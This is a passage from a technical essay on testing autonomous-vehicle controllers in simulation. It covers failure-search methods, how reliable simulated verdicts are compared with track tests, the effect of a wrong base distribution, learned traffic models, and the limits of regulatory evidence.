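| Random (Monte Carlo) | none | 2,000 | 0% | none found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
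| DiFS | 1,000 | 300 | about 3% | $0.52 |

This shows that both methods can work on commercial software, which earlier studies had left open. It doesn't show how rare the collisions are. By the 3/n rule, 2,000 random tests without a failure are compatible with a failure probability of up to 0.15%, and the study doesn't use the learned methods to estimate that probability.

Adaptive stress testing found far more collisions than DiFS, but less likely ones. The log probabilities of its errors summed to about −2,870 per run on average, compared with −1,491 for DiFS. This is surprising for a method designed to find the most likely failure. The penalty for runs without a collision probably contributed. When Warner and colleagues reduced the penalty from 10,000 to 1,000 in preliminary tests, the errors became much more likely, but the failure rate fell from 96% to 72%.

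The search was also sensitive to its settings. With a learning rate of 0.0003, 96% of runs ended in a collision, but with 0.001 or 0.00005, only 3% did. A team that chose either of the last two rates might have concluded that the truck was much harder to crash than it was.

DiFS produced nine collisions and ten near misses (time to collision below 1.5 seconds) in 300 test runs. Warner and colleagues class four of the collisions as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than its physical limit of 7 m/s², and they attribute the other five to the planner. This division is not clear-cut, because the required braking passed the limit an average of only 0.23 seconds before impact. The other vehicle may have entered the truck's path that late, or the truck may have had time to brake earlier.

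To find out what the collisions had in common, researchers applied principal component analysis to 300 failures from adaptive stress testing. This technique looks for a few patterns that can be added together in different amounts to reproduce most of the variation in a dataset. The researchers sorted the patterns into three groups and converted each group back into a typical sequence of position errors. Replaying these sequences caused collisions in every scenario they tried.

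The errors just before the collision mattered most, and the truck collided only when those errors placed the other vehicle too far to the left. Sideways errors followed nearly the same course in every failure. Errors along the road varied more, and three patterns explained only 40% of their variation.

The analysis identifies perception errors that the planner cannot handle, which gives engineers something specific to fix. It does not show that the truck's sensors make such errors, because the program generated them. Instead of measuring real sensor errors, Warner and colleagues treat their distribution as an upper limit and argue that a truck whose sensor errors stay within it should be at least as safe.

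That argument accounts for the size of the errors but not for whether they depend on one another. The study adds up the log-probabilities of the individual errors, which treats them as independent. Twenty independent errors in a row would all point left about once in a million sequences. A slightly misaligned sensor could produce a small leftward error at every step. A failure that looks extremely rare under this distribution could therefore be common in a truck with that fault.

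The study also provides little evidence about failures that neither method found. It has no reference failures, so it reports no density or coverage. The three groups describe only what one trained agent did, and Warner and colleagues warn that adaptive stress testing tends to settle on a single pattern. DiFS is meant to find more varied failures, but nine collisions are a small sample. A mode that made up a tenth of the failures DiFS can generate would have a 39% chance of not appearing among the nine. *WM-Cov* (2026), which proposes standards for tests in learned simulators, similarly warns that many failures without coverage may all be of one narrow type.

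### Where the reference failures come from

Every coverage score in these studies depends on random simulations that had already produced failures.

| Study | Task | Random simulations | Failure probability | Reference failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruse and colleagues (flows) | Racing car | 1.05 million | 1 in 160 | about 6,500 |
| Wang and colleagues | Intersection, car from north | 2.5 million | 1 in 1,300 | 1,892 |
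| Delecki and colleagues | Intersection | 6 million | 1 in 5,000 | about 1,200 |
| Wang and colleagues | Intersection, car from south | 707 million | 1 in 690,000 | 1,028 |
| Delecki and colleagues | Moon landing | 2 billion | 1 in 1.8 million | about 1,100 |
| Warner and colleagues | Commercial truck | 2,000 | at most 1 in 670 | 0 |

A reference set of this size can still miss a rare failure mode, in which case missing that mode would not lower a falsifier's score.

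For a mature controller, even a set of 1,000 failures may be impractical to collect. Each random simulation of the truck took about 47 seconds. If the truck fails at the highest rate consistent with the 2,000 passes, collecting 1,000 reference failures would take one machine about a year. If it fails once in a million runs, collecting them would take about 1,500 years. Many machines can share the work, but engineers who could run that many random simulations would already have a direct estimate of the failure probability and would have less need of a learned falsifier.

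Researchers can make failures more common so that they have something to measure. Wang and colleagues set the level of sensor noise at the intersection "to ensure a reasonable failure rate". A falsifier with good coverage under those conditions may still miss failures when the sensors are better, because large sensor errors can cause different kinds of collision than small ones. Testing a weaker controller, such as the Intelligent Driver Model, has the same drawback.

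Engineers could also use the pooled collisions from several learned methods as the reference set. Low coverage of the failures from adaptive stress testing would prove that DiFS misses some, but even with high coverage, both methods could have missed the same failures.

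## Would searching the whole simulator settle what happens on the road?

A complete search that found no failures would prove that the controller passes every scenario in the parameter space in simulation. The car could still crash on the road, because the simulator might show a pass where the real car would fail, or the dangerous situation might not be in the parameter space.

A wrong base distribution matters once some scenarios fail, as some normally will, because other drivers can force a crash. Engineers then need to know how common the failing scenarios are, and a wrong distribution may make them look rarer than they are.

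### Does the same scenario always give the same run?

Passing a simulated scenario settles it only if the simulator would give the same result again. The cruise-control simulation in the 2021 study was deterministic, but large driving simulators often are not. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) reports five runs of one scenario in CARLA, the city-traffic simulator, all with the same random seed. The runs produced two different driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2. They matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics engine computed different motions. A test that checks only whether a collision occurs would have given the same result in all five runs.

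Other simulations vary even without a collision. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes 30 runs that gave different results despite identical settings and no added sensor noise. One cause was that parts of the program work at their own pace and exchange messages, so a short delay on the computer can change the run. The other was the solver inside the motion controller. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky, meaning that the same test might pass once and fail the next time.

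If a scenario fails in one run out of ten, five runs have a 59% chance of all passing, and it takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. If the scenario fails in one run out of a hundred, that takes 299 runs. Running each of the 20,000 cruise-control scenarios from the earlier example 299 times would take about three weeks, and could still miss rarer failures.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running tests in two simulators and prioritizing those that give the same result in both, since these are probably less flaky. This helps filter out failures that only one simulator produces. However, a test can pass in both simulators and still fail on the real car.

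### Repeating simulated tests on a track

The most direct check is to stage simulated scenarios with a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with a Lincoln sedan running Apollo, an open-source driving system. They built a simulated copy of a test site in California. In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. The specification required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 m apart.

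Fremont and colleagues simulated 1,294 scenarios, of which 2% violated the specification. They chose seven scenarios to stage with a pedestrian dummy and ran each several times.

| Result in simulation | Scenarios | Track runs | Failures on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Pass, close to failing scenarios | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Pass, far from failing scenarios | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulator was useful for choosing track tests. Eight people needed half a day to set up, and another half day allowed only about 25 runs. Of the eight runs based on simulated failures, five also failed on the track, one with a collision.

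A pass in simulation was less conclusive. Of 15 track runs of scenarios that had passed in simulation, 14 (93.3%) also passed. Even if the runs were independent, one failure in 15 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%. In the run that failed, the car came within 1.94 m of the pedestrian. In simulation it had stayed 5.85 m away, a wider margin than in one of the two scenarios chosen as clearly safe.

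Because most simulated scenarios pass, even a low error rate among passes can hide many failures. If the track results held for all 1,294 scenarios, about 16 of the 26 that failed in simulation would also fail on the track, and so would about 85 of the 1,268 that passed. The simulator would then have missed more than four fifths of the track failures. The actual share is probably lower, because two thirds of the track runs of passing scenarios were deliberately close to known failures. Still, the simulator would have found most of the track failures only if the error rate among passes were below about 1.3%.

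Some of the disagreement came from the track tests. A person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out, and minimum distances ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m across five runs of one scenario. To allow for this, Fremont and colleagues used the recordings to reconstruct four track runs, then simulated each one five times.

The Skorokhod distance measures the largest deviation between two timed paths of the car, in metres or seconds. The average distance between a track run and its simulations ranged from 5 to 11, compared with about 1 to 4 between repeats of the same simulation.

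If engineers had a guaranteed limit on such deviations, a simulated pass with enough margin would guarantee that the real car also passes. For example, if the real car were never more than 5 m from its simulated position and the pedestrian moved exactly as simulated, a simulated distance above 7.5 m would guarantee the required 2.5 m. None of the seven scenarios had a simulated distance above 6 m, and four track runs cannot establish a limit for all other runs. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulation was not accurate enough to derive guarantees about the real car. They used a version of Apollo from January 2019, so their percentages may not apply to current systems.

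### Which part of the simulation is wrong?

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried to find out where such errors come from. They used a model car with a camera and a depth sensor on indoor tracks, and tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system is a neural network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. The modular system detects obstacles from depth measurements, plans a path around them and follows it.

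Researchers compared real driving with ordinary simulation and two mixed forms of testing. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the real car moves, but the driving system receives simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the system receives real sensor data with simulated objects inserted.

On a track with easily visible obstacles, neither system failed in any form of test. The table shows how many runs failed on a harder track, with obstacles in and just after a bend, and in a room the end-to-end system had not been trained in.

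| System and track | Real | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, harder track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, harder track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

The modular system failed in four of eight real runs on the harder track but in none of the simulated runs. With so few runs, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation, however, because the real car completed all eight runs when Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The failures therefore came from errors in detecting obstacles, which caused no failures in the simulation. Even a complete search of that simulator could miss these failures unless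 its parameters included the kind of sensor errors that caused them.

For the end-to-end system on the same track, the simulation produced failures that did not happen in the real world. The network had been trained on real camera images, so the simulated images were probably unlike its training data. The false failures remained in vehicle-in-the-loop testing, which made the car's motion realistic but kept the simulated images, and they disappeared in mixed reality.

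The simulated motion was also inaccurate. In left turns, the simulated car's turning radius was 0.81 m smaller than the real car's 1.79 m. But Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that differences in perception contributed more to the differences in behaviour.

A full-size car has different sensors and drives much faster, so the failure rates do not apply to it. Mixed reality also requires a real car driving in real time, so it is better suited to checking the results of a search than to running thousands of scenarios.

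### When a fast simulator and a detailed one disagree

Engineers often search in a fast simulator that simplifies the sensors and the physics. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) measured how often these simplifications change a test's verdict. They ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator. Some tested Autoware Mini, a small version of the Autoware driving system, with a crossing pedestrian or a car cutting in. The others tested FrenetiX, a motion planner, in highway lane changes.

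The simulators gave the same pass or fail result in 78.5% of the scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Most of these matching results were passes, and only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both simulators.

The paper says that when the simulators disagree, the simple one has usually missed a failure, but the precision and recall figures in a footnote imply that false alarms are more common. The footnote also seems to swap the two systems, because its figures match the stated agreement rates only if the labels are switched. With the labels switched, the simple simulator missed failures in about 5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 13% for FrenetiX. It reproduced only about a quarter of the detailed simulator's failures for Autoware Mini and a ninth for FrenetiX.

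These errors can make a search's results useless. For the cutting-in car, six searches in the simple simulator ran about 610 tests each, and the detailed simulator confirmed no failures from them. Searches in the detailed simulator found an average of 129 failures in 320 tests. A complete search of the simple simulator would not have helped, because it would find only failures that occur in that simulator.

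SimFusion trains a classifier to predict whether the two simulators will agree on a scenario, and uses the simple one only when agreement seems likely. In the same amount of time, it found on average 2.1 times as many failures as searching in the detailed simulator alone, but it missed some. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator in the detailed one, 20% failed for the pedestrian scenario and 16% for FrenetiX. The detailed simulator also only approximates real driving, and the study did not include a real car.

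### What if the base distribution is wrong?

An accurate simulator still needs the right probabilities to estimate how often a car will fail. Let p(x) again be the probability of scenario x under the base distribution, and r(x) its probability in real traffic. If no failing scenario is more than k times as common on the road as the base distribution says, then

r(x) ≤ k · p(x) for every failing scenario x

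Summing both sides over all failing scenarios shows that the failure probability on the road is at most k times the failure probability under the base distribution. If k is 20, an audit that bounds the probability of unknown failures at one in a million under the base distribution therefore bounds it at 20 in a million on the road.

The value of k can be large even if the distribution describes ordinary driving well. Suppose engineers model the front car's acceleration with a normal distribution that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s². Braking harder than 7.5 m/s² then has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. If drivers actually brake that hard in one scenario in 100,000, k is at least 35.

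If the engineers cap braking at 7 m/s² because they have no recordings of anything harder, the base distribution gives harder braking a probability of zero. No value of k can correct this, and tests drawn from the distribution provide no bound for such cases. The most that engineers can say is

failure probability on the road ≤ k · P + u

where P is the failure probability under the base distribution and u is the real probability of everything it excludes. Only data from the road can limit u. By the 3/n rule, limiting it to one in a million takes 3 million independently recorded scenarios, none of which falls outside the distribution.

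A limit on the overall difference between the two distributions helps less. If no event's probability differs by more than ε between the simulator and the road, the failure probability on the road is at most P + ε. With an ε of 1%, a bound of one in a million in the simulator becomes a bound of slightly more than one in a hundred on the road.

### How realistic are learned traffic models?

Many simulators now use models that learn from recorded traffic how other road users move. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists results from a public benchmark based on recordings by the self-driving car company Waymo. Each model receives about a second of recorded traffic and continues the scene for eight seconds, and the benchmark scores how closely the result resembles real traffic. The best learned model scored 0.7855, compared with 0.8330 for the recordings.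 A model in which every road user keeps a constant velocity scored 0.3985.

By this measure, the best model is 89% of the way from the crude model to the recordings. But the score summarizes ordinary motion and does not limit k for rare events.

Collision counts show a much larger gap. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, counted collisions among all moving road users for four learned models. Between 15% and 36% of the simulated scenes contained a collision, compared with 5.2% of the recorded ones. Even the recorded rate is too high for real crashes in nine-second scenes, so the count probably includes road users whose measured outlines merely overlap, and the figures are useful only for comparison. Per road user, the models produced about six to seven times as many collisions as the recordings contained.

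The paper traces some of the unrealistic behaviour to things the recording car's sensors could not detect. If a driver brakes for an obstacle hidden from those sensors, the data show a car stopping for no apparent reason, and the model may learn to do the same. The paper proposes a correction that, for one model, reduced the share of scenes with a collision from 15.7% to 10.8% but also lowered the realism score from 0.765 to 0.719. A higher realism score therefore does not necessarily mean a more accurate collision rate.

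A simulator that produces too many collisions does not necessarily give a cautious safety estimate. The bound holds only if every kind of failing scenario is common enough in the simulation, and a simulator could produce far too many rear-end collisions while never producing a cyclist who falls over.

The failures that searches find can also differ from real ones. In *Synthetic vs. Real*, Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi compared simulated collisions of Apollo with collisions that manufacturers had reported from test drives in California, using five attributes, including weather, lighting and type of collision. The individual collisions were broadly similar in the two sets, but the attributes were distributed very differently. Some difference is unsurprising, since the simulated collisions came from a search for dangerous scenarios and the real ones involved various companies' cars.

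### A simulator that was right about the previous version

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a simulator that correctly predicts a car's real accident rate may not do so after a change in the driving policy, the software that decides how to drive. Suppose a simulator predicts one policy's accident probability to within 10⁻⁹. Engineers then install a new policy that, with a probability of 10⁻⁸, does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The old policy never did this, so the simulator may not model how drivers react to it. The simulator would then show no accident, although the new policy's accident probability is at least ten times the 10⁻⁹ target.

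Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the policy itself. Their example, like controller B, shows what can happen but not how often. The model-car experiments are a real case of the same problem, although the cause there was perception, not the reactions of other drivers. On the harder track, the same simulator made one driving system look worse than it really was and the other look better.

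The best reply is that engineers can validate a simulator without using any policy's accident rate, by checking how its simulated road users respond to each situation and to each action of the tested car. A new policy changes how often situations arise, but not how people respond to a given situation. If the simulated responses are right in every situation the new policy can bring about, the simulator's predictions hold for that policy too.

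In principle, a sufficiently accurate simulator could settle what happens on the road, but that accuracy is hard to achieve. Suppose that at each time step, the simulator's probability for any response is wrong by at most ε. Over N steps, its estimate of the accident probability is then wrong by at most N · ε. An hour of driving at ten steps per second has 36,000 steps. Keeping the error below 10⁻⁹ by this argument therefore requires an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and nobody can measure human reactions that precisely.

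There are also no recordings of how people respond to something no car has ever done. Engineers could restrict a new policy to actions that the recordings cover, or compare the simulator with track tests again for each major version. Either would make the simulator more credible for the new policy, though not to within one in a billion.

### Situations that nobody put into the simulator

The track study by Fremont and colleagues varied three parameters, all describing one pedestrian who walks in a straight line. A complete search of that parameter space would not show how the car handles two pedestrians, or one who turns back. Engineers can add parameters for these cases, which makes the space much larger, but they can do so only for cases they have thought of.

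Testers often expect a controller that passes a hard test to pass easier ones too, which is close to the monotonicity assumption described earlier. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call this property rationality. They also define determinacy, which means that a car that completes a manoeuvre from one state should also complete it when started from any later state in that manoeuvre. Most of the eight open autopilots they tested lacked these properties. For such an autopilot, passing tests inside the parameter space is weak evidence that it will handle even milder situations outside it. Li and colleagues conclude that strong enough guarantees are impossible with the current state of the art, and recommend designing autopilots to have both properties.

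The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise when nothing in the car is broken, such as low sun blinding a camera. It classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers can test the known hazardous scenarios and improve the design. The standard also requires them to look for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example through long road tests, and to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but not to prove that no hazardous scenario remains.

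Engineers can roughly estimate how often new types of situation will appear on the road. They sort the situations already met into types and count the types that have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides this count by the amount of driving. If 40 types have occurred exactly once in 100,000 hours, a new type should appear about every 2,500 hours. The result depends on how finely the engineers sort the situations, and it does not show how many of the new types would be dangerous.

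Regulators also accept evidence that falls short of a guarantee. According to Song and colleagues, the European Union's rules require manufacturers to test reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios as well as those observed in traffic. The EU regulation on fully automated vehicles, as adopted in 2022, allows simulation as evidence if the manufacturer shows that its simulation tools are credible, which includes comparing them with physical tests. The regulation combines simulation with track and road tests, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and reports on problems after the vehicle is approved for sale. United Nations guidelines from the same year recommend a similar combination.

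Monitoring after release avoids the simulator's errors because it records real cars in real traffic. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive two hours a day covers 7.3 million hours a year. If a year passes without a fatal crash, the fatality rate for that software on those roads is below one in 2.4 million hours, with 95% confidence. This would be better than the human rate of one in a million hours, but confirming the target of one in a billion would be as impractical as with test drives. Monitoring can also reveal situations that nobody put into the parameter space, but only after a car has met them on a public road.
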